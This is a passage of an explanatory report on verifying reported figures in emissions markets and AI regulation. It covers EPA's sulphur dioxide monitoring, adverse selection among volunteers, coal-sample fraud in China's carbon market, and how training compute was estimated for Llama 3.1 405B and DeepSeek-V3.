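Full compliance means only that plants held enough allowances for the emissions they reported. To examine how well EPA checked those reports, its Office of Inspector General took a random sample of 77 generating units and recalculated the results of 231,132 daily tests, 2,231 quarterly tests and 887 accuracy audits (*EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems*, 2019). The units had passed 99.32 percent of the accuracy audits. In every case the underlying data supported the reported pass or fail. The office found some clerical errors, such as plants recording that they had passed the ordinary standard when they had passed the lenient one, but none that made the data invalid.

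These were checks on numbers that the plants had submitted. EPA had to visit a plant to find out whether its monitor was working. Between January 2016 and June 2018, it audited only 16 of more than 1,000 facilities on site. At that rate it would take over 150 years to visit them all. Nine of the ten state agencies that the inspectors contacted did no such audits, and the tenth had done none recently. The 16 visits led to 50 recommendations, nearly all about problems that EPA could not have found remotely. Most concerned out-of-date plans, incomplete maintenance logs or the wrong procedure for missing data.

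The record is strong evidence that plants followed the reporting rules and somewhat weaker evidence that every reading was accurate. People can tamper with meters, just as they can falsify the coal samples that some carbon markets rely on. In 2016 the owner and the manager of a Massachusetts power plant pleaded guilty to charges arising from monitor tampering and false emissions reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But tampering is a crime, and the volunteers could receive too many allowances without it.

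### A strict baseline that volunteers could still beat

A volunteer's allowances equalled its average fuel use in 1985–87, measured as heat, multiplied by the lowest of four emission rates:

- its actual rate in 1985
- its legal limit in 1985
- the higher of its actual rates in 1989 and 1990
- the strictest limit for 1995–99 that was already law in November 1990

The original rule used only the two rates from 1985. Regulators tightened it after environmental groups objected that owners who volunteered would receive allowances they did not need. The final version gave owners much less freedom than forest developers had, since they could not choose a distant reference area or a steeper curve.

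A rule that is right on average can still go wrong when participation is voluntary. For example, two units might each be offered 10,000 allowances when, without joining, one would emit 7,000 tons and the other 13,000. The rule is exactly right for the pair. But the owner of the cleaner unit can join, change nothing and sell 3,000 allowances, while the owner of the dirtier one would have to cut 3,000 tons before having any to sell, and so stays out unless cuts are very cheap. If only the cleaner unit joins, total emissions can rise by 3,000 tons. Economists call this adverse selection. The regulator can't easily prevent it, because owners know more than the regulator does about their future emissions.

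Montero identified 620 units that were eligible to volunteer, of which 182 did. The two groups had been moving in opposite directions for years.

| Sulphur dioxide, thousand tons | 182 volunteers | 438 eligible units that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,377 | 2,104 |
| 1990 | 1,272 | 2,386 |
| 1993 | 973 | 2,505 |
| 1995 | 853 | 2,884 |
| Allowances for 1995 | 1,329 | none |

By 1993, the volunteers' emissions had fallen 29 percent from their 1985 level, while those of the other eligible units had risen 19 percent. Montero assumes that the opportunity to volunteer caused none of this decline, because applications opened only in February 1993 and took at least six months to approve.

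To estimate what the volunteers would have emitted in 1995 had they not joined, Montero used data on 1,852 units that did not have to join until 2000, including the volunteers. He found no sign that volunteering had changed how much fuel a unit burned, so he kept fuel use at its actual 1995 level. He then modelled each unit's 1995 emission rate from its 1993 rate, its distance from a source of cheap low-sulphur coal, state pollution limits and other features. After controlling for these, he found that volunteering was associated with a drop in the emission rate of about 21 percent of its 1993 level. Without that drop, he estimated, the volunteers would have emitted 1,079 thousand tons.

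The volunteers had 476,000 more allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. Montero estimated that 226,000 of these reflected cuts they made because they had joined, and that about 250,000 were excess allowances, which corresponded to no cut. The 95 percent confidence interval for the real cuts is 74,000 to 378,000 tons, which implies an excess of 98,000 to 402,000 allowances.

This surplus is calculated the same way as an offset, as baseline minus observed emissions, so it can be compared with the forest results. The baseline was only 23 percent too high, but the volunteers received credit for about 2.1 times the cuts they really made. The comparable ratio for forest projects was 10.7. One would expect a lower ratio when the seller could not choose the baseline, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

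Better monitors would have made little difference. If every volunteer's concentration and flow monitors had read low by the median errors of 2021, the group would have under-reported its emissions by roughly 50,000 tons, a fifth of the estimated excess. The actual shortfall would have been smaller, because some monitors read high and the correction for low readings would have recovered part of it.

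Montero's counterfactual is an estimate. If the volunteers were going to become cleaner after 1993 for reasons his model missed, some of the 226,000 tons would have disappeared anyway and the true excess would be larger. He used the same model to look for a separate downward trend among the volunteers between 1988 and 1993 and found none. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, since something could have changed after 1993.

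Units also volunteered for reasons other than excess allowances. Some could cut emissions cheaply, which was the reason for letting them in. Others joined by January 1995 to avoid stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a different group of pollutants, that would have applied from 2000. Montero compared these motives in 316 coal-fired units for which he had cost data. In his model, a unit with average characteristics had a 32 percent chance of volunteering. Raising its expected excess allowances by one standard deviation increased that chance to 84 percent. Raising its 1993 emission rate, which he used as a sign that cheap cuts were available, by one standard deviation instead increased it to 70 percent.

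### Cheap coal and the cost of the mistake

Most of the early decline in emissions had little to do with the law. A steep fall in rail rates made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming's Powder River Basin cheap enough for Midwestern plants that had burned dirtier coal. EPA had forecast rising emissions, but many units became cleaner to save money, and a few states had also tightened their own limits. Cleaner units that were eligible to volunteer could collect allowances based on the coal they used to burn. Forest projects could similarly benefit when deforestation fell for unrelated reasons.

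Cheap coal also makes it harder to tell how much the programme cut emissions. EPA reports that sulphur dioxide emissions in 2022 were 93 percent below their 1995 level. Meters measure the tons emitted, but not how much of the fall the programme caused.

For 1995, Montero weighed the benefits of letting units volunteer against the costs, using the allowance price of $129 as the cost of a cut at a compulsory unit and $55 as the cost at a volunteer unit.

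| Effect | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers make cuts more cheaply | 226,000 × ($129 − $55) | +16.7 |
| Other plants use excess allowances instead of making cuts | 250,000 × $129 | +32.3 |
| Harm from extra emissions in 2000, discounted at 8% a year | 250,000 × $300 ÷ 1.08⁵ | −51.0 |
| Net | | −2.0 |

Montero concludes that adverse selection tended to outweigh the savings. If one ton does $300 of harm, the losses and savings are nearly equal, with a 95 percent interval from a net loss of $25 million to a net gain of $21 million. His case is stronger at the estimates of harm he cites, which run from $314 to EPA's own $2,326 per ton. At the top of that range, the net loss reaches several hundred million dollars.

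Despite the loss, admitting volunteers was not necessarily a mistake, since few people foresaw how far the cheap coal would spread. An earlier version of the study, Montero's *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation* (1997), finds that the provision might have looked worthwhile given what regulators knew beforehand. The damage was also limited. The excess equalled about 7 percent of the allowances that plants had saved by the end of 1995, and from 2000 hardly anyone was left to volunteer. In an offset market the problem has no end date, because the sellers are always volunteers.

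### The same problem in India and China

The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations carbon market, gave wind farms in developing countries credits for the electricity they generated, on the assumption that it replaced power from the existing grid. A third party verified the generation. But in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power went to farms that would very likely have been built anyway. They looked for credited farms that were larger, windier and closer to a grid connection than an uncredited farm built in the same state and year. If the worse site was worth building on without credits, the better one should have been too. Of 476 credited farms, 257 met this test. In 2011, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits, while ten miles away a developer built a 7.5-megawatt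 farm on a less windy site without them. Hidden disadvantages might explain a few of these cases, but Calel and colleagues found that they would have to match the programme's decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result. They also calculate that awarding credits by lottery would have wasted fewer of them.

In Chinese manufacturing, the same programme attracted firms that were about to grow. *Paying to pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) reports that firms with registered projects had projected a 20 percent fall in emissions, but their emissions rose 49 percent over four years. The paper's model attributes 70 percent of the rise to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval. It attributes the rest to the projects, which made the firms more efficient and so encouraged them to produce more.

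## Falsified coal samples in China's carbon market

China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power plants, calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal it burns, whereas the American sulphur dioxide programme measures pollution in the smokestack. The calculation depends on laboratory tests of coal samples. In 2021 and 2022, officials found that consultants had altered test reports and advised power companies to submit fake samples. The resulting figures were false even though calculating them did not require estimating what emissions would otherwise have been.

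### From coal to carbon dioxide

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment gives the formula in its 2021 rules for power plants, *Guidelines on Accounting Methods and Reporting for Corporate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*:

emissions = coal burned × heat per tonne × carbon per unit of heat × share oxidised × 44/12

Plants weigh the coal on its way to the boiler or, if they can't, use deliveries and stocks to work out how much they burned. Laboratories measure how much heat a tonne gives off and what share of the coal is carbon. Dividing the carbon share by the heat per tonne gives the carbon per unit of heat. The ministry assumes that 99 percent of the carbon oxidises for every type of coal. Multiplying by 44/12 converts tonnes of carbon into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

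If a plant has tested its coal for carbon, the heat per tonne cancels out of the calculation, and its calculated emissions depend only on the coal's weight and carbon share. The weight can be checked against production logs, stock records and suppliers' invoices. The carbon share may come from a single monthly sample, which workers make by mixing small amounts of coal set aside each day. If somebody swaps that sample, the laboratory can test it correctly and still report a false figure.

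### What a test report was worth

A plant without a valid carbon test had to use a default of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat for every kind of coal. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant burns a million tonnes of coal a year, each tonne gives off 20 gigajoules, and a proper test would find 0.027 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. The defaults in the table are official.

| Source of the carbon figure | Tonnes of carbon per gigajoule | Emissions, tonnes of CO₂ | Excess over the test |
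|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test (assumed) | 0.02700 | 1,960,000 | |
| Default before June 2022 | 0.03356 | 2,436,000 | 476,000 |
| Default from June 2022 | 0.03085 | 2,240,000 | 280,000 |

The old default raises the plant's calculated emissions by 24 percent but not its allowances, which depend on how much electricity it generates, so the plant would need another 476,000 allowances. China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys*, a briefing from early 2022, values 2 million tonnes of allowances at 100 million yuan, or 50 yuan each. At that price, a test report would save the plant about 24 million yuan, while the fine for forging data was 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

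An honest test would have saved plants just as much as a falsified one, but some could no longer test their coal. According to S&P Global (2022), companies had to pay for surplus emissions from 2019 and 2020 in the market's first compliance period, and some had burned that coal without keeping monthly samples. They could either accept the default value or invent a sample. American plants also face a harsh default when a monitor fails, but they can escape it by repairing the monitor.

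S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022) attributes the falsification to the high default. The article draws on a report by SinoCarbon, a consultancy that the ministry had criticised for careless checking. That gave SinoCarbon a reason to blame the rules, but the arithmetic still supports its explanation.

It is hard to tell how much pollution the fraud concealed. If the plant in the example had faked a test result of 0.027 and its coal actually matched that figure, its reported emissions would have been correct, although the evidence for them was worthless. If its coal was dirtier, the fake result would have hidden real emissions. China Policy describes a plant in Inner Mongolia whose reported emissions fell by about 2 million tonnes. If that was the difference between a fake result and the default, the plant's true emissions may have exceeded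 its reported ones by much less than that.

### The cases of 2021 and 2022

The first case came to light on 2 July 2021, two weeks before trading began. The city government of Wuhai, in Inner Mongolia, released documents showing that provincial authorities had punished a company for falsifying data related to its allowances, according to Carbon Pulse's *Municipal govt confirms company caught falsifying China ETS data* (2021). Between October and December, China's environment ministry sent 31 teams to check companies' emission reports, supervise coal sampling and monitor production data, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*.

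On 14 March 2022 the ministry named four firms that had served power companies. Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy, knew that some clients had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and advised them to prepare fake ones. It tampered with test reports for companies including Inner Mongolia Erdos High-tech Materials, and misreported the coal they burned and the heat they supplied. In its contracts, it promised to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits.

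Some plants handed over their coal samples all at once instead of every month. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) describes how Zhongtan Nengtou still issued monthly reports for them and changed the recorded dates of when it received and tested the coal. The ministry found similar violations at the Liaoning Dongmei testing institute.

The other two firms, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, were verifiers, whose job was to catch such falsification. The people who signed SinoCarbon's reports had not done the checks. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "mainly walked around and took pictures" during site visits, and claimed to have checked original coal records that did not exist. SinoCarbon responded that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents.

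The ministry's *Interpretation of the Notice on Key Work in Managing Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reports in 2022* (2022) leaves the choice of verifiers to provincial authorities, so plants choosing lenient verifiers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Verification is also of little use if the verifier never opens the records, regardless of who pays.

Zhang Xiliang, a chief designer of the market, attributed many data problems to inexperience and said some companies were using legal loopholes in the coal rules, which could not count as fraud. That may well explain missing samples and calculation mistakes, but it doesn't explain altered dates. The ministry published individual cases but no rate, so they don't show how common either kind of problem was.

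### How the records gave the fraud away

Records that other people hold can reveal a forged test report by contradicting it. If a laboratory dated twelve reports a month apart but the samples arrived in one delivery, the delivery record shows that the dates are false. The ministry's teams found contradictions of this kind. Some projects had several sets of production figures and coal tests with different values. Laboratories had issued monthly reports for plants that had not sent monthly samples, and verifiers had vouched for records that nobody could produce.

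Chemistry also limits how far a plant can plausibly understate the carbon content of its coal. The ministry's rules list natural gas at 0.01532 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, a little under half the old default for coal. A laboratory that reported the same figure for coal would be claiming that coal contained no more carbon per unit of energy than gas. A plant that lied only about carbon content therefore could not plausibly halve its reported emissions, whereas the choice of method could change a forest baseline more than tenfold.

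Once a plant has burned its coal and thrown the sample away, the coal can't be retested. It did have a particular carbon content, though, so an investigator can still look for the supplier's analysis or test coal from the same mine. A forest baseline estimates how much clearing would have happened without the project, so there is no sample to test or delivery to trace. A developer who based that estimate on a distant reference area didn't have to forge any documents.

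### Closing the gaps

From April 2022 the ministry required plants to have the carbon content of their coal tested every month by an accredited laboratory. The laboratory must also measure the same sample's heat content, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture. This makes forgery harder, because coal with less carbon usually gives off less heat. If a forger lowers only the carbon figure, it will look too low for the heat content, and the heat figure may also differ from the plant's own tests. Within 40 days of the end of each month, the plant must upload its fuel records and test reports to a government platform.

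The ministry also barred verifiers from trading in carbon, advising the plants they check, or using staff who had worked for those plants in the previous three years. It told provinces to be cautious about hiring the verifiers it had named.

In June 2022 it cut the default by 8.1 percent, to 0.03085. A later edition of the rules, *Guidelines on Accounting and Reporting for Corporate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, adds a lower default of 0.02858 for unconventional coal units. The record-keeping rules address the specific kinds of fraud found in 2019 and 2020. Plants must keep each day's sample for two months after reporting the result and each mixed monthly sample for twelve months, along with the postage slips for samples and proof of payment to the laboratory. The laboratory must record when each sample arrived, how much it weighed and which month it represents.

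Local officials read what the plants upload. In 2024 Chongqing had 32 power companies in the market, which would have made 384 monthly filings. Chongqing's environment bureau reports that the city's technical reviewers found 286 problems and sent filings back 203 times, mostly because the evidence was incomplete or did not support the reported figures. Two companies had 14 rejections each, more than their 12 monthly filings, so the reviewers must have rejected some filings more than once. This is much closer scrutiny than a site visit with a camera, though the reviewers checked documents rather than the coal itself.

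### Penalties in 2026

Fines were slower to change. In July 2021 a vice environment minister, Zhao Yingmin, promised regulations to fill the legal gap on punishing false data, according to S&P Global (2021). China Policy reports that the Inner Mongolian plant had to pay for its missing allowances but faced no further penalty, and that the law set no penalties for consultants. In August 2023 China's highest court and prosecutors extended the criminal offence of falsifying documentary evidence to agencies responsible for carbon data fraud, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023).

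The State Council, China's cabinet, brought in new trading regulations in May 2024 and revised them in August 2026. China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026) sets out the changes for companies that surrender too few allowances:

| Period | Fine for surrendering too few allowances |
|---|---|
| From 2021 | 20,000 to 30,000 yuan |
| From May 2024 | 5 to 10 times the market price of the missing allowances |
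| From August 2026 | 1 to 5 million yuan, then 5 to 10 times the market price if the company misses a new deadline |

Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* reports that regulators used these powers to fine a company in Ningxia 424 million yuan for failing to surrender allowances for its 2023 emissions. Regulators can easily see such a shortfall, but a plant with a fake test result surrenders enough allowances to cover the emissions it reports, so it looks compliant until somebody discovers the true figure.

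The reward for cheating has also grown. Allowances traded at about 97 to 99 yuan in August 2026, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), which expects the price to keep rising because the government has tightened supply. At 98 yuan, the gap between the test result and the 2022 default in the example would be worth about 27 million yuan. That is more than the gap under the old default was worth, even though the new gap is two-fifths smaller in tonnes. The market now also covers steel, cement and aluminium, and SinoCarbon warned in 2022 that emissions were harder to account for in industries outside the power sector.

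### Keeping a measurement honest

Inspectors need access to the plant as well as to its uploads. The 2026 revision raised the minimum fine for obstructing an inspection from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan and made managers personally liable, but it left the maximum at 200,000 yuan. A plant with millions of yuan at stake might choose to pay the fine, though turning inspectors away would look suspicious.

The sample is still the weakest point. Accreditation makes it more likely that a laboratory tests coal properly, but the laboratory can test only the coal it receives, which the plant normally collects. Retained samples help if inspectors retest them and nobody has swapped them as well. Having an outsider collect some samples without warning would be a better check. According to China Policy, some market participants would rather install continuous monitors in the stacks than rely on coal samples.

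Lowering the default further would not solve the problem by itself. If the default matched the average coal, only plants with cleaner coal would bother to test, and total reported emissions would be too low. The sulphur market had the same adverse selection problem. The 2021 rules limited this by barring plants that had tested their coal from returning to the default in later years. A default should be high enough to make testing worthwhile, but it should apply only to periods when plants knew in advance that they had to keep samples. Otherwise, plants that kept no samples can avoid the penalty only by forging them.

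If a regulator assumed that AI chips ran at full speed whenever their logs were missing, developers would be more tempted to falsify records than coal plants were under the old default. At typical utilisation, that assumption would multiply the compute figure by 1.7 to 5, whereas the coal default raised reported emissions by 24 percent in the example. A developer near a legal threshold who had kept no logs of an old run would have good reason to fabricate them.

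## From chip-hours to operations: Llama 3.1 405B

AI developers normally calculate training compute from other quantities, much as Chinese coal plants calculate their carbon dioxide emissions. Few publish enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Meta published enough for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, so outsiders can see which parts of the compute figure Meta could have recorded and which someone had to assume or choose.

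### Meta's figures

Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The parameter formula then yields:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta reports the same total and describes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations as the training budget it used to choose the model's size. The published figure therefore looks like a planned amount that the standard formula reproduces, and there is no sign that Meta measured it directly.

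The hardware formula needs chip-hours. Meta's model card, a fact sheet reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, puts these at 30.84 million, on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Nvidia's instructions for benchmarking the model, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. Meta reports utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training. At 40 percent, the calculation is:

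30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This estimate is 16 percent higher than the parameter formula gives, but the difference doesn't change which legal thresholds the model crosses. The total would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if utilisation were below about 9 percent, and would exceed California's 10²⁶ only if it were above 91 percent. The chip-hours and a data sheet are therefore enough to place this model between the two. For a model close to a threshold, the details below could determine which side it falls on.

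### Why the totals differ

Erben and colleagues report a detailed count that includes the operations relating tokens to one another, which the parameter formula leaves out. It comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more. For each token, the number of these extra operations is roughly:

12 × layers × width × passage length

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which means it represents each token with 16,384 numbers. Meta trained it mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens. With those dimensions and that passage length, training takes about 0.2 trillion extra operations per token, on top of 2.4 trillion from the parameters. In passages 16 times as long, which made up about 5 percent of the training, the extra operations outnumber those from the parameters.

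But half of this extra work is unnecessary because it compares tokens with later ones, which a model may not use when learning to predict the next token. Leaving out those comparisons gives a total of about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, in line with the detailed count that Erben and colleagues report. Including them gives about 4.3 × 10²⁵. Nvidia appears to include them, since its figure for an 8,192-token passage is 9 percent above the parameter formula's. Two careful analysts can therefore differ by several percent in their counts for the same model.

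Interruptions account for some of the remaining difference. A single faulty chip can stop the whole job, and Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected. Meta says useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time but the utilisation figures cover only chips that were training, the hardware total should be up to 10 percent lower.

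| Calculation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus the necessary comparisons between tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus all comparisons between tokens | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation, less 10% lost time | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at full speed | 11.0 × 10²⁵ |

The hardware total would match the detailed count exactly if useful training took up 92 percent of the time. This fits Meta's statement but may be a coincidence. Raising utilisation from 38 to 43 percent raises the total from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered utilisation by only about 1 percent. The chip-hours may also cover some training after the main run. All of these estimates except the full-speed ceiling lie within about 25 percent of one another. By comparison,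 when researchers built alternative baselines for four forest projects, the highest was on average more than 14 times the lowest.

### Required and performed operations

Utilisation is the hardest of the hardware formula's inputs to interpret, because it depends on which operations count as useful. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates utilisation for an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Each of the model's A100 chips processed about 380 tokens a second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 trillion operations a second, or 47.5 percent of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. The paper arrives at 49.5 percent from the same speed. Counting the operations used to compare tokens with each other would account for the difference.

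Recomputation makes a bigger difference. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards them and runs the forward pass again. The chips then perform about eight operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass, two in repeating it, and four in the backward pass. The same paper quotes a formula from Megatron-LM, a system for training large models, that includes this factor of eight.

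Chips can therefore perform about 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that requires 10²⁵. Engineers distinguish model utilisation, which counts only the required operations, from hardware utilisation, which counts all the operations performed. Chips that work at half their peak speed and recompute everything have a hardware utilisation of 50 percent and a model utilisation of 37.5 percent. In this case, using hardware utilisation in the formula would overstate the required operations by a third, and using model utilisation would understate the performed operations by a quarter.

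Recomputation hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta reports model utilisation and its engineers saved enough memory to train on 8,192-token passages without recomputing. If they had recomputed everything, the chips would have performed about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the same model.

The European Commission (2025) lets developers leave recomputation out of their totals. This makes sense if compute is a proxy for capability, because repeating a calculation doesn't improve the model. But it complicates inspection, because repeated operations also use chip time and electricity. An inspector who found a third more activity than the reported total explains would have to establish whether the developer was recomputing or training something else. A power meter couldn't distinguish the two, but the training code would help.

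An estimate based on model utilisation, the figure developers usually publish, leaves out recomputation, so it can't serve as a ceiling. This weakens one argument for the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues describe hardware-based estimates as a natural ceiling because they typically capture all computation, which is true of chip-hours at peak speed and of chip-hours multiplied by hardware utilisation.

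### Number formats

An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who wrongly assumed Meta had trained in 8-bit format, and kept utilisation at 40 percent, would get 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The parameter formula avoids this mistake because it doesn't use peak speed.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore perform up to twice as many operations in the same chip-hours, and must report them all. Some experience supports counting operations equally. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with as many 16-bit operations.

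Many training runs mix formats, and the developer can account for this if they know which format the chips used at each stage. This is harder when several programs share a chip, because the utilisation records don't separate them. Erben and colleagues recommend then using the peak speed of the smallest format, although this may overstate the total.

The rule is harder to apply to much smaller number formats. BitNet, an experimental type of model, stores its parameters as one-bit numbers and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula could fall to about 0.16 for large models of this kind. For a model with as many parameters and tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, that would reduce the total from 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to 1.0 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. However, they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saving, which is about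 38-fold, and the Commission's rule counts operations regardless of how much energy each one uses. If developers adopt such models widely, regulators will have to say explicitly how to count their operations.

### An energy figure without a meter

Electricity use seems to be a third way to check the total. The H100s Meta used are rated at 700 watts each, so 30.84 million chip-hours at that power come to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

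This figure adds no new evidence because it is the chip-hours multiplied by a constant. The model card's 700 watts is the chip's peak power capacity, not its measured power draw. The card also gives greenhouse gas emissions estimates for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and each comes to 0.41 to 0.42 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of this rated energy. If Meta had reported half the true chip-hours, the energy and emissions would have halved too, and the card's figures would have been just as consistent. The method is also thinly documented. A reader on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* Llama 3.1, and noticed that the paper linked from the card appears to be about Google.

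Readings from a real power meter would be much more useful. A chip can't draw much more than its rated power for long, so 21.6 gigawatt-hours measured at the chips would imply at least about 31 million chip-hours. A developer that reported only 15 million would have to explain where the rest of the electricity went. The readings would not show how many of those hours went into this model, or how many of the operations were required. But they would still be harder to falsify than a spreadsheet, particularly if the electricity supplier kept its own records.

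### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues found that hardware and parameter estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4 across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The factor for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.16, so its two estimates agree better than most. With that much spread across models, a developer that halved one of its two estimates would not necessarily stand out. The comparison also includes only models whose developers had disclosed the inputs for both methods, and companies with something to hide are unlikely to have done so.

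Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would combine them using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. This limits the effect of an error in either one. If a developer halved one estimate and reported the other correctly, the combined figure would be 29 percent too low. They also suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

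One of the European Commission's own examples may fail that test. Its guidelines describe an unnamed "Model H", which has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The model is almost certainly Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which Nvidia's *Model Information* page lists the same chip-hours and up to 9 trillion training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the parameter formula to Llama 3.2 1B and gets 5.4 × 10²², a twelfth of the Commission's figure.

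The two would agree only if utilisation had been about 4 percent, far below the usual range of 20 to 60 percent. Meta may have run this small model inefficiently, or the chip-hours may include work that the parameter formula misses. According to Nvidia's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, a technical description of a related model, Meta also trained the 1-billion-parameter version on the outputs of two larger models. But the model card lists the time spent generating those outputs separately, so that work doesn't explain the gap by itself. Nothing here suggests dishonesty, but a large disagreement shows that at least one input or assumption is wrong for the purpose, and somebody with access to the logs has to find out which.

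### What agreement can prove

The two totals always match if the developer calculated utilisation for the whole run from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens. Chips, time and peak speed then cancel out of the hardware formula, so the totals would match even if the chip count were wrong.

Meta's figures provide a slightly better test, because its utilisation figures describe particular stages and configurations, while its chip-hours cover the whole job. By the simple formula, 30.84 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation could have processed about 18 trillion tokens. Meta reports 15.6 trillion, which is plausible given interruptions and the computation spent comparing tokens with one another. This rough agreement makes some honest mistakes unlikely, such as a misplaced decimal point or chip-hours that cover only half the run.

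Comparing the two totals offers little protection against a consistent lie. If Meta had reported 7.8 trillion tokens and 15.42 million chip-hours, both totals would have been halved and would still have differed by 16 percent. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraudulent reporting. There is no sign that Meta did this, and the company would have gained little, since 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations is still above the EU threshold. A developer whose true total was 1.5 × 10²⁵ would have more reason to try, because halving that total would bring it below the threshold.

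Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can download it and count the parameters, but the token and chip-hour figures are harder to verify. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates AI models on openness, says Meta published code for running a smaller Llama 3.1 model but not for training it, and did not fully document the training process. Meta also trained the 405B model on its own clusters, so there is no cloud invoice to compare with the model card.

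*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that would not rely on the developer's word alone. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared training on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether it gave the reported results. They would then compare the compute needed for all the declared work with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters in the data centre. For this comparison they would need to know how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. Until it is solved, a developer could pass off some undeclared training as inefficiency in the training it had declared.

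## The reported training cost of DeepSeek-V3

An accurate compute figure can still mislead people about what a model cost. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called DeepSeek-V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The chip-hours behind that figure look sound, but they exclude all the research before the final training run, so the many people who took it as the price of building such a model were mistaken.

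### What the $5.6 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the total into three stages. DeepSeek ran all of them on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 designed for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Further training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $10,000 |
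| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips and calculated the cost from the measured hours of chip use and an assumed rental price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour for similar chips. At those prices, V3's chip hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

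DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. The main training would have taken 2,048 chips 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the parameter formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed nearly three times as many in the reported time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas, roughly 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure. It puts their cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. As with Llama 3.1, such checks can't detect a lie if the false figures agree with one another, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek lied.

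Directly after the total, DeepSeek says the figure covers "only the official training" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3's "full training" but doesn't mention the exclusion.

### How people read the figure

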